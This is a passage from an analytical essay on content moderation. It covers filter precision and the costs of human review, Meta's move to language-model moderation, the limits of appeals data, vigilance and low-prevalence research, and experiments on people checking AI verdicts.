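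The sociologist Thomas Davidson found that, in a content moderation task, language models wrote longer reasoning about the cases on which people took longer to decide. Reasoning length may therefore be another sign of difficulty, which a platform could use to choose posts for closer review. The finding also suggests that people and models find the same posts difficult, which is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that people will be strong where models are weak. It does not show how often they make the same mistakes, because a long deliberation may end in the right answer.

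### Triage and the reviewers it assumes

Although the classifiers could not reliably identify hateful tweets, their scores were useful for ranking tweets for review. About half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2 per cent. In a million tweets with the average prevalence of hateful tweets, reviewers who read only the 32,000 with the highest scores would find about 1,450 of the 2,900 hateful ones, but they would read about 21 other tweets for each hateful one.

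Tonneau and colleagues conclude that software should choose what people review, and people should decide whether to remove it. They argue that fully automated removal would leave more hate online and delete more legitimate speech. They expect independent reviews, training and clear guidelines can keep human errors low, especially for extreme hate speech, on which their annotators agreed most.

To see how much this arrangement could achieve, they simulated it. The share of tweets that people can review each day is:

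p = (M × r × h) / (k × V)

Here M is the number of moderators, r the number of tweets each reviews per hour, h their daily hours, k the number of people who review each tweet and V the number of tweets posted. The simulation assumed 100 tweets an hour, eight hours a day and three reviewers per tweet, so 100 moderators could review about 26,700 tweets a day. It put tweets with high hate scores and many early likes, replies and reposts at the front of the queue, because harm depends on how many people see a tweet.

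With the platform's reported staff numbers, this prevented only 24.5 per cent of exposure to hate speech on average across six languages. English, French and German users would have benefited noticeably, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were left almost unmoderated. Preventing 80 per cent of exposure in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9 per cent of Twitter's annual revenue. For English alone it would cost 1.3 per cent, well below the maximum fine of 10 per cent of turnover under the UK's Online Safety Act. The researchers therefore attribute the persistence of hate speech to how platforms spend money rather than to technical limits.

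The cost is lower than that of a complete review because attention on Twitter was uneven. About two-thirds of hateful tweets received no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the top 11 per cent received 80 per cent of the engagement. The simulation uses engagement in those ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure the exposure that removal would prevent, but in practice that engagement would already have happened by the time the tweets were ranked. The estimate holds only if later engagement follows the early pattern.

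A more important assumption is that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see, but only 254 of the 423 tweets above, or 60 per cent, were labelled hateful by at least two annotators. If moderators did no better and a removal needed two votes out of three, the estimate of 24.5 per cent would fall to about 15 per cent. Moderators might improve with practice, and hateful tweets might be easier to notice in a queue where they are less rare, but moderators might also do worse after several hours. A platform could remove a tweet on a single vote, but that would delete more harmless tweets, and the simulation does not count those deletions.

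The same assumption makes a single reviewer look like good value. Having one person check each tweet instead of three cuts the cost of preventing 80 per cent of exposure from 7.9 to 2.6 per cent of revenue, with no loss of accuracy. The simulation cannot measure the benefit of second and third opinions, because it assumes that the first reviewer is always right. Its results are a good reason to use filters to select posts, but they rest on comparing the measured errors of software with people who are assumed to make none.

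The 2022 data are also a limited guide to moderation now. The platform's owner, staff and rules have changed since then, and the study covers only text from one day. The staffing figures come from late 2023, after large job cuts. OpenAI has released stronger models than GPT-5.1, and a platform's own filter can use the conversation and the author's history, which the filters in this test did not have. Hate speech will probably stay rare, though, so low precision is likely to remain a problem.

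### Meta's shift to language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside companies. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these systems are built on large language models and that the companies supplying human moderators include Accenture. Meta reported that in early tests its systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. It said the systems also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

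Some of this advantage probably comes from information rather than judgement. In one of Meta's examples, the software stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta says each of these looks harmless to a person reviewing the account. A reviewer who saw all three together might also have become suspicious.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to let AI take the lead only after it has consistently outperformed existing systems in all tests, including comparisons with Meta's most experienced reviewers. Meta says people will still write the policies, evaluate the models, and make the final decision when someone appeals after their account is disabled.

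Meta has nevertheless been quick to shift review work from people to language models. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a *Financial Times* report that the models had already taken over roughly half of the review requests that used to go to people. Meta planned to raise that share above 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year. Its main argument for the shift was that in tests since March the models had made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 per cent more violations. The tests were internal, as heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* notes. Sources told the *Financial Times* that the shift would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI, but Meta denies that this is the motive.

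These figures are hard to judge without a published method. The news site Infobae points out that the available accounts do not define a mistake or list the languages tested, and that nobody has independently verified the results. A "mistake" could mean a wrongful removal, a missed violation or either. The results also depend on who decided the correct answers and whether the human reviewers worked at their normal speed.

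An average can also hide large differences. In an invented example, human reviewers make 100 mistakes in a test, 80 on English posts and 20 on posts in other languages. A model makes 64 mistakes on the English posts and 23 on the others. Its total of 87 is 13 per cent lower, but it makes 15 per cent more mistakes in the other languages. Meta's claim could therefore be true while users who write in smaller languages receive worse decisions than before.

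Meta's results are compatible with those of Tonneau and colleagues because the two tests set different standards. A filter can disagree with careful annotators too often to work alone and still make fewer mistakes than a hurried moderator. According to The Decoder, Meta trained its models on past decisions by human reviewers. If individual reviewers make random mistakes, a model trained on many reviewers' decisions may be more consistent than any one reviewer. The model will probably also repeat any errors that reviewers share, so it could outperform the average reviewer without having any judgement that reviewers as a group lack.

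Some of Meta's employees doubt that the models are ready. On 25 November 2026, *The Guardian* reported anonymous accounts from several of them, who described "skeleton teams" and said that layoffs had cut some moderation groups by half or two-thirds. One of them, quoted in HuffPost Greece's article *Meta*, had tried to consult a team and found that it no longer existed. The employees said that the software misunderstands nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removes legitimate posts. They also thought that its mistakes spread further because it works much faster than people.

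Meta replied with the same figures of 13 and 10 per cent and added that users can appeal. It denied enforcing its rules according to people's politics or activism. The employees may see failures that an average hides, but they cannot tell us how common those failures are, and they may be biased because they watched colleagues lose their jobs. Their point about speed does reveal a gap in Meta's argument, because a model that makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes per decision but twice as many decisions makes 74 per cent more mistakes in total.

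Counts of disputed removals do not resolve the disagreement. Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Infobae, citing the website Tech Times, reports that 514 of these occurred on Meta's platforms. HuffPost Greece and a bdnews24 article, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), give 657 as the figure for Meta alone. The organisation had counted 210 incidents on Meta's platforms in all of 2025, so the number rose sharply by either account.

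But an organisation may also receive more reports because more people have heard of it. Infobae stresses that the incidents do not prove that each decision was wrong or that AI caused it. Meta says it removed most of the affected accounts in Brazil to comply with court orders or election rules. In those cases, a human reviewer might have reached the same decision.

In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board hopes that language models will reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations, improve moderation in languages with few resources, and spare reviewers some of the psychological harm of the work. Its worries include bias, invented information, and difficulty with sarcasm, humour and coded language. It also questions whether the models can protect human rights during a crisis.

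The Oversight Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system and is preparing guidance for the whole industry. On 1 October 2026 it asked the public for evidence on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, and for ways to audit them. Its access may let it examine claims that outsiders cannot, but the public can check its conclusions only if Meta lets it publish the underlying data.

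### What appeals can and cannot measure

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse a decision. It also lets users take disputes to independent bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe. Reversals are a readily available but imperfect measure of error. People choose which decisions to appeal, so the appealed cases are not a random sample of all decisions.

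Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. One in five users whose posts were wrongly removed appeals, as does one in fifty of those who broke the rules. That produces 380 appeals, of which a perfect reviewer reverses 200, or 53 per cent. If one in ten of the rule-breakers appeals instead, there are 1,100 appeals and the reversal rate falls to 18 per cent, although 10 per cent of the removals were wrong in both cases. Differences in reversal rates between platforms could therefore reflect differences in their users, or in how easy the appeal form is to find, more than differences in their moderation.

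The reversal rate also depends on the quality of the second review. A reviewer who confirms every removal without reading the post produces no reversals, so a filter can look perfect when its oversight is only nominal. If similar software handles the appeal, it may misread the post in the same way as the first system. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that users who lose their accounts by mistake often have only more AI to appeal to. Meta's promise that people make the final decision would not help a user whose appeal never reaches a person.

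Many appeals receive no answer. Repro Uncensored documented a reply in only 98 of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, and according to Infobae, nobody knows whether a person wrote those replies. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh submitted 2,828 appeals to Meta for users and received no response to nearly half, according to Hamit (2026), in *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content*. These cases came from users who objected to Meta's decisions, so they do not represent all Palestinian posts. They date from 2021 to 2025, before the March 2026 announcement, so the language models introduced since then cannot be the main cause of the missing replies.

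Wrongly approved posts are even harder to count this way. An author whose post is removed has a reason to complain, but there may be no reader who reports a hateful post and then contests the platform's decision to leave it online. Removal totals do not supply the missing count. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, for instance, records the removal of over 344,000 adverts for apps that create fake nude images, but nobody can calculate precision or recall from that figure alone.

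Researchers can avoid these problems by drawing a random sample of all posts. Tonneau and colleagues were able to do this because Twitter gave outsiders unusually broad access to its data in 2022. Platforms have been restricting such access since then, so a similar audit of the language models that now make many of these decisions would probably need the platforms' cooperation.

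## Laboratory studies of sustained attention

Test items like those in the Twitter audit can miss brief slips of attention. Psychologists have studied such slips since the 1940s, mostly with tasks far simpler than moderation. The great advantage of these tasks over a real queue is that the experimenter knows the right answer to every item.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators on patrol over the Bay of Biscay noticed fewer and fewer German submarines as their watches went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to care. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his results in 1948. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes his test. A pointer moved around a blank white dial, one step each second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and the participant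 had to report the jump. Shalev gives the rate as 12 jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 in half an hour. At either rate, at most one movement in a hundred was a target.

Some participants watched for two hours without a break. According to the US National Research Council's *Vigilance and Target Detection* (1993), their detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Later experiments with many other tasks found a similar pattern. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it can begin within a few minutes.

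Mackworth also looked for remedies. Participants who took a half-hour break after their first half hour recovered completely. Others waited for a telephone message during the two hours. When it came, it encouraged them to try harder, and they immediately detected far more jumps. But briefing participants to expect more signals at a certain time made no difference. Noyes, in a short history of this research, adds that shorter work periods, feedback on performance and, in the short term, amphetamines helped. The telephone message both interrupted and encouraged participants, so it is hard to say which worked. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, credit the interruption, because urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

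### Why detection falls

The oldest explanation is boredom. Watching a pointer demands very little, so a person's general arousal falls and they become less ready to respond. MITRE, an American research organisation, attributes one version of this theory to Welford, who argued in 1981 that arousal falls over time and cited physiological recordings of operators at work. The theory fits the effects of amphetamines and a ringing telephone.

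Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, reject the assumption that monitoring is easy. On their account, a person who keeps watching uses up a limited capacity for processing information faster than she can restore it. They cite ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the brain, which change as performance declines, and participants' reports that they became less engaged and more distressed, especially on harder tasks. Grier and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, also cite the heavy workload that people report. Without the blood-flow evidence, the theory would be close to circular, because the main sign that capacity had run out would be the same decline in performance that the theory is meant to explain.

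A third theory is that people's capacity for attention stays the same, but some of it shifts from the task to unrelated thoughts, such as what to have for dinner. This may happen because their control over attention fails or because they decide that the task does not need their full attention.

These theories suggest different working conditions for a moderator. If boredom is the problem, a change of task should help as much as a rest. If she has exhausted some capacity, she needs rest, and a demanding new task could make things worse. If her mind has wandered, a brief interruption might be enough to bring it back. Klein and Feltmate expect no single theory to be sufficient, because several causes can operate together and to different degrees in different jobs.

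Another explanation for the decline involves no failure of attention. Participants usually begin by overestimating how common targets are, and they report fewer as they learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported the idea that this contributes to the decline. A moderator who learns in her first week that nearly everything in her queue is harmless might adjust in the same way.

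### Less willing or less able

Signal detection theory offers a way to tell a reviewer who can no longer see violations from one who has become reluctant to report them. The theory assumes that each item gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a target, and that she reports it if the evidence exceeds a cutoff. Two measurements are needed: the hit rate, which is the share of targets she reports, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items she reports by mistake. They give two quantities:

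d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64. The measure d′ is the observer's sensitivity, meaning how well she separates targets from everything else. The measure c is where she puts her cutoff. It is zero if she favours neither answer and rises as she becomes more reluctant to report a target.

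Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of violations at the start of a shift and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless posts. Three hours later she catches 80 per cent and wrongly flags 2 per cent. Her d′ has barely changed, from 2.93 to 2.90, but c has risen from 0.18 to 0.61, so she can still tell the posts apart but wants more evidence before she flags one. If her hits had fallen to 80 per cent while her false alarms rose to 10 per cent, d′ would have dropped to 2.12 and c would have stayed almost unchanged at 0.22. An employer that measured only the share of known violations she caught could not distinguish the two cases. Skinner and Giesbrecht make this objection to much vigilance research in *Beyond detection rate* (2025).

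Greater reluctance to remove posts is not always bad. In a queue of 10,000 flagged posts with 460 violations, roughly the mix in the earlier example, the first reviewer would later miss 46 more violations than at the start but wrongly remove 286 fewer harmless posts. Many people would prefer the later performance if the violations were ordinary rudeness, but not if they were threats against a child.

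The remedy depends on what has changed. A reviewer who has become too reluctant to flag posts may need rest less than feedback, different penalties for the two kinds of error, or a button that sends doubtful posts to a colleague. A reviewer who is losing sensitivity needs a slower pace, a shorter session or a clearer display. Reviewers may also sometimes answer without taking in the item at all, a possibility outside the standard theory. Changing the penalties would do little about these lapses, but an interruption or a second reader might help.

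Since the early 1960s, researchers have disagreed about why people detect fewer targets over time. One team at that time found a shift in the cutoff for reporting a target, and another found a loss of sensitivity. For a time the evidence seemed to favour a loss of sensitivity, which a 1995 meta-analysis found in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. But much of this apparent loss may come from how sensitivity is calculated. Someone whose cutoff becomes stricter might wrongly report one harmless item in 1,000 at first and one in 5,000 later. Over a few hundred items she will probably make no false alarms in either period, so the experimenter sees her hits fall while her false alarms stay at zero, and the formula gives a lower sensitivity.

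In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek had participants watch a stream of words and respond to names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added names of other animals as lures to prompt false alarms. They compared responses to targets with responses to lures and found that participants' cutoff for responding had shifted but their sensitivity had not declined. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) objected in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* that Thomson and colleagues had misread earlier research and used an atypical task. The same five critics then ran the word task on 130 people in a laboratory and reported in *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018) that they replicated the results when they used nonparametric and corrected measures.

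*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a larger experiment, run under conditions likely to reveal any loss of sensitivity. Its 356 participants judged the distance between two small marks in flickering visual noise, 40 times a minute. Over time they became more reluctant to report, lapsed more often, and guessed "yes" less often when they lapsed, but the data gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think it goes too far to rule out such losses in every case. The dispute is not settled, but reluctance and lapses now have much firmer support as explanations for the decrement.

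### Tasks closer to reading content

Moderators have to interpret words rather than spot faint marks. Cognitive vigilance tasks are a little closer to this work than perceptual ones, because their targets differ from other items in meaning or value instead of appearance. Results have been inconsistent. In experiments from 1984, participants watched pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when a target was any pair that differed by no more than one, but rose when a target's digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Some later studies found declines, while others found small effects or none.

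In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2024) suggest that errors on a task that requires comparing digits are probably blunders or guesses, because anyone who looks properly at a 3 and a 4 knows that they differ by one. Signal detection theory does not describe such errors. Other supposedly cognitive tasks were partly tests of eyesight. When participants looked for lower-case letters among capitals, for example, performance declined most when other letters crowded the display or the letters appeared away from the centre of vision.

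Their own task avoided both problems. Participants imagined that they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds the screen showed four three-digit numbers, each representing the activity on one server. The numbers averaged 490 in normal periods and 510 during an attack, with a standard deviation of 20 in both cases. Participants pressed the space bar if the four numbers together looked like an attack. Attacks occurred 20 per cent of the time. Someone who averaged all four numbers perfectly could reach a d′ of 2.0, compared with at most 1.0 for someone who used only one.

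The researchers recruited 200 people online and analysed data from 180, after excluding those who performed too close to chance. The session lasted 12 minutes, and the researchers compared the first four minutes with the last four. Participants caught roughly three-quarters of the attacks and raised a false alarm in about 30 per cent of normal periods. Both rates fell by about one percentage point, too little to be clear evidence of any decline.

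Although these totals stayed steady, a statistical model that separated attentive responses from guesses showed changes. The estimated share of trials on which participants lapsed rose from about 5 to 7 per cent, and the chance that they guessed "attack" during a lapse fell from 70 to 56 per cent. Their averaging became more accurate, perhaps through practice, which partly offset the lapses. The cutoff did not change. Participants still rated the mental effort at 80 out of 100, so a task can feel exhausting before performance visibly suffers.

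This is mildly encouraging for moderation, but two features of the experiment probably helped the participants. They knew from the instructions that normal activity averaged below 500 and attacks above it, which gave them a fixed number to judge against, and no hate speech policy provides one. Targets were also common. In another study with digits, where at most 2 per cent of items were targets, detection fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. The tasks differed in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but the share of targets in moderators' queues can be much closer to 2 per cent than to 20.

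### When violations become rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look at each item for as long as they want. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It differs from the vigilance decrement, which depends on how long someone has been working. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* also notes that classic vigilance tasks used brief signals, while radiologists and baggage screeners examine images that remain visible until they move on. Posts usually stay visible to moderators in the same way.

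People miss rare targets partly because they set a higher cutoff for reporting one. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets make fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and they answer "absent" sooner, after looking at fewer objects. They stop early because they have so rarely found anything. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* notes that radiologists miss up to 30 per cent of cancers, and that in more than a third of those misses they never look directly at the area around the cancer. A moderator could similarly read two harmless paragraphs of a long post and click "approve" before reaching the threat in the third.

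Expertise does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and enforced slower responses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one improved detection, which was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and participants received feedback. Searchers then found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts lowered their cutoff for reporting a target instead of improving their search.

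Incentives have helped in some experiments. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, participants detected rare targets better when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same, although prevalence still influenced them more than reward did. An employer could therefore weight missed threats more heavily than missed spam when scoring moderators. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that test items, which airports also use, did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

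In all these experiments, the target, such as a gun in a suitcase, has a stable definition. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, studied categories with unclear boundaries. They showed participants dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them about the change or paid them to be consistent. Participants who judged whether faces were threatening also widened that category as threatening faces became rarer.

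In the experiment closest to moderation, participants acted as an ethics committee and decided whether to approve proposed studies. Some proposals were plainly acceptable, some plainly unethical and others ambiguous. When the experimenters reduced the number of unethical proposals, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones, although nobody had changed the standard. They seem to have judged each proposal partly against the others they had recently read.

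When violations are rare, a reviewer can therefore become both too lenient and too strict. She may miss a clear threat because she stops reading early, then an hour later remove a sarcastic remark that she would have approved in a queue with more abuse, because her standard for a violation has shifted. Telling her to be stricter would reduce the first error and increase the second. A platform that tracked only her total removals might see no change, because the two errors can cancel out.

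Feedback appears to affect which way people's judgements shift when a target is rare. In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) also used coloured dots. They found that people who were told after each answer whether they were right became more reluctant to report the rare colour, while people who got no feedback became readier to report it. Moderators seldom learn the right answer straight away, which would suggest that, with borderline posts, the greater danger is that they widen their definition of a violation. This may not hold for long videos, which moderators have to search, because the dot task involves no searching. If the operator later trains a filter on the moderators' decisions, the filter may also learn the wider definition.

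### Short breaks

Mackworth's half-hour rest is expensive for an employer, so researchers have looked for shorter alternatives. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which participants watched a clock and also responded to flashes of light. Those who had a 30-second interruption every five minutes showed a much smaller decline than those who worked straight through. In another early study, a longer interruption restored reaction times more than a short one.

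In *Brief and Rare Mental "Breaks" Keep You Focused* (2011), Ariga and Lleras argued that people lose hold of a goal they keep in mind continuously, much as they stop noticing a constant sound, and that briefly switching to another goal would renew it. Their participants did a visual vigilance task while remembering some digits. Performance declined steeply among those who recalled the digits only at the end, but not among those who had to recall them occasionally during the task, even though the second group did extra work and had no rest.

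If this effect were reliable, a platform could keep moderators alert by giving them a few seconds of another activity. It would also count against the theory of depleted resources, since extra work ought to deplete them faster. Helton and Russell tested brief mental breaks the following year and did not find that they prevented the decline. In *Rest Is Best*, Helton and Russell (2015) compared different interruptions and found that rest restored performance better than another task did. This result favours depletion over boredom, which a change of activity should have relieved. The findings on sensitivity count against depletion, which is supposed to make people worse at telling targets from non-targets. The recent modelling studies did not find that.

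There is a stronger case for giving moderators real rest than for interrupting them in clever ways, whatever the underlying mechanism. The experiments do not establish how often moderators should rest. Airports limit how long a screener watches the X-ray display, but an interval that suits X-ray images may not suit an hour of videos, some of them distressing.

### What these tasks leave out

Klein and Feltmate describe a persistent conflict between control and realism. To measure sensitivity well, experimenters need many false alarms, but people watching for rare events in real life often make very few. A task designed to produce more false alarms may no longer involve the kind of watching that Mackworth set out to explain.

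A moderator who spends 20 seconds on a post also sees fewer items, three a minute compared with 40 in the cybersecurity task, and a fast stream of items generally makes the decline worse. The 1995 meta-analysis included only four conditions that combined a slow pace with symbols such as letters or digits, the combination nearest to reading posts. Moderators also have to respond to every item, whereas most participants in these tasks pressed a key only when they saw a target. Having to choose may keep a moderator more engaged, or it may just lead her to click "approve" by habit.

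Practice could help moderators maintain their performance. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which participants trained over several hundred trials until they recognised the targets automatically, after which their performance stayed stable throughout the session. An experienced moderator may recognise a familiar slur or a known scam in this way. Irony and new coded language still require deliberate thought, and performance that relied on such thought declined in the same experiment.

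Moderators may look away from an image because they have seen too many like it, and they may disagree about what breaks a rule, as the Twitter annotators disagreed about hate. Participants who count the jumps of a pointer face neither problem. A low hit rate in moderation can therefore reflect distress or a different reading of the rule as well as fatigue, and d′ cannot separate these causes without a trustworthy answer for each post.

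Most of these tasks also left people to judge each item without a filter's label, so they did not test for automation bias.

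## Experiments in which people check an AI's verdict or draft

Someone watching Mackworth's clock has to decide for herself whether the pointer jumped. A moderator who opens a flagged post already has an answer, as does a physician who opens a reply drafted by a language model. Starting from an answer tends to reduce the search for evidence. Instead of reading the post, recalling the rule and comparing them, the moderator can just check whether the answer looks acceptable, and a plausible wrong answer usually does. Even if she reads everything, she may anchor on the verdict, meaning that she starts from it and adjusts less than the evidence warrants.

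Accepting the answer also saves effort, which can be sensible. If a proper check takes a minute and the filter is wrong on one post in 50, she spends about 50 minutes for each error she could find. Whether the advice helps her overall depends on how often it is right:

change in accuracy = (1 − e) × g − e × l

Here e is the AI's error rate, g is how much her accuracy rises when the advice is right, and l is how much it falls when the advice is wrong. If g is 10 percentage points and l is 40, advice improves her overall accuracy only if the AI errs less than 20 per cent of the time. Readers therefore can't tell much from overall accuracy alone about what would happen with a better or worse AI.

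Anchoring can be very strong, even among experts, and experience only partly protects against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. All these radiologists saw suggestions, so the drop reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

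### Reporting illegal posts

The Digital Services Act lets people notify a platform of content they believe is illegal, and Article 16 requires them to explain why. This is hard without legal training. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested two kinds of AI help on 450 people in Germany recruited through an online panel. These were ordinary users rather than moderators, but like moderators they had to match a post to a rule.

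Each participant went through a simulated feed of ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. The illegal posts involved banned symbols, drug sales, or incitement to crime or hatred. To report a post, participants chose a provision of German law, marked which elements of the offence were present, quoted evidence and recommended an action such as removal. A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third used a system the researchers call XAI (explainable AI), which highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it. The rest used EvalAI (evaluative AI), which highlighted nothing and let them inspect arguments for and against several provisions.

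In both AI groups, the help was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other. Some errors were near misses, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. Others named a related provision that was too broad, or an irrelevant one, such as a privacy law. XAI highlighted the wrong provision and justified it. EvalAI was also misleading, because it gave stronger arguments for the same wrong provision than for its rivals, but it still showed the alternatives.

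| Hypothesis | Result | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| H1: When the AI is wrong, EvalAI users choose the right provision more often | 74.0% against 46.0% with XAI | Yes |
| H2: Their choices are also legally closer to the right one, with less benefit for out-of-scope errors | Closer overall; less benefit for out-of-scope errors; no detectable difference between near misses and overbroad errors | First part yes, second part partly |
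| H3: When the AI is right, accuracy is similar but XAI is faster | 82.0% with EvalAI, 86.7% with XAI; median time 236 against 204 seconds | Accuracy inconclusive; speed yes, narrowly |
| H4: EvalAI users write better explanations | No reliable difference between any of the groups | No |
| H5: Some kinds of error do more damage, and EvalAI reduces it | Near misses did most damage to accuracy, and EvalAI helped most there; explanations did not change | For accuracy only |
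| H6: EvalAI reduces excessive removals and misrouted reports | With overbroad errors, 91.7% chose a severe action, against 81.5% with XAI (not significant); nearly everyone misrouted out-of-scope cases | First part no, second part untestable |

For H1, Sekwenz and colleagues estimate that EvalAI multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 11 for near misses. Calculated from the overall percentages, the factor is about 3.3. EvalAI helped least with out-of-scope errors, probably because people could already see that the advice was irrelevant.

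Which system a platform should prefer depends on how often its AI is wrong. XAI users were 4.7 points more accurate when the AI was right and 28 points less accurate when it was wrong. If both differences were exact, XAI would give better results overall only if the AI erred less than about 14 per cent of the time. But the 4.7-point difference could easily be due to chance. A further test also failed to show that the two systems were equivalent to within five points, so it is unclear whether EvalAI makes people less accurate when the AI is right. The evidence that EvalAI is slower is borderline, with p = 0.0498 in one test and p = 0.064 in another.

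Choosing the right provision did not lead people to write better reasons or propose milder action. According to the abstract, XAI can make users' explanations worse than unaided ones, but the ratings of those explanations show no significant difference. Everyone had to mark legal elements and cite evidence on the form, which may have brought all three groups to a similar standard. A platform may therefore still receive a correctly classified report with a poor justification and an excessive request.

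None of the hypotheses about accuracy compares assisted users with unaided ones, so the 46 per cent could mean that XAI led people away from answers they would have got right, or it could partly reflect a hard task on which wrong advice gave them no help. The researchers dropped 39 of their 489 recruits, either for technical problems or because they had reported harmless posts. Excluding the second group matters because in practice those people would have sent false alarms to a moderator.

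### Advice that helped more than it harmed

Courts have a review problem much like a platform's. If a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can request a default judgment, and court staff must check that the paperwork meets the law. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives as many as 30,000 of these requests a year in debt collection cases. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, although the files average about 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10 per cent should have led to a smaller award, and 32 per cent needed amendment before judgment was granted.

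The team then built an assistant on a language model, GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, the assistant finds passages in the case files and checks that the quotations appear there before recommending "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". The reviewer sees the recommendation, an explanation and the quoted evidence, and can open the original page with the passage highlighted.

Sixty-six law students took part in a four-hour study that included 80 minutes of training. Half the case reviews came from students with the assistant and half from students without it. With the assistant, average accuracy on a requirement rose by 5.3 points, from about 88 to 94 per cent, and average time fell by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9 per cent. The largest gains came where students had to search many pages for a fact. For example, they made 62 per cent fewer errors on the balance of the debt.

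On some requirements, assisted students over-relied on the assistant, accepting wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. But they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and right recommendations corrected many more errors than wrong ones caused. Assisted students were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. That would be the synergy that Gaube and colleagues describe, although Worledge and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant.

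However, averages can hide what happens to rare defects. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect serious enough to reject the case. Unaided students caught eight and assisted students nine. Assistance most clearly improved detection of requests for more money than the original complaint had asked for, from 11 of 18 to 17 of 18. Detection of missing proof of who owned the debt stayed at three of six. Much of the overall gain came from fewer false alarms about valid cases rather than from catching more violations.

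These results are compatible with the harm that wrong advice did to radiologists and users of XAI, because the court assistant was right on about 93 per cent of judgments, whereas XAI was wrong on half the illegal posts. The students could also check a date of last payment against a highlighted line in seconds, while finding it themselves might have taken minutes. Some questions in content moderation are similarly quick to check, such as whether an account has posted the same link 50 times. But a quotation from a post cannot settle whether the post is ironic, because the reviewer still has to interpret the words herself.

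### Reviewing drafts to patients

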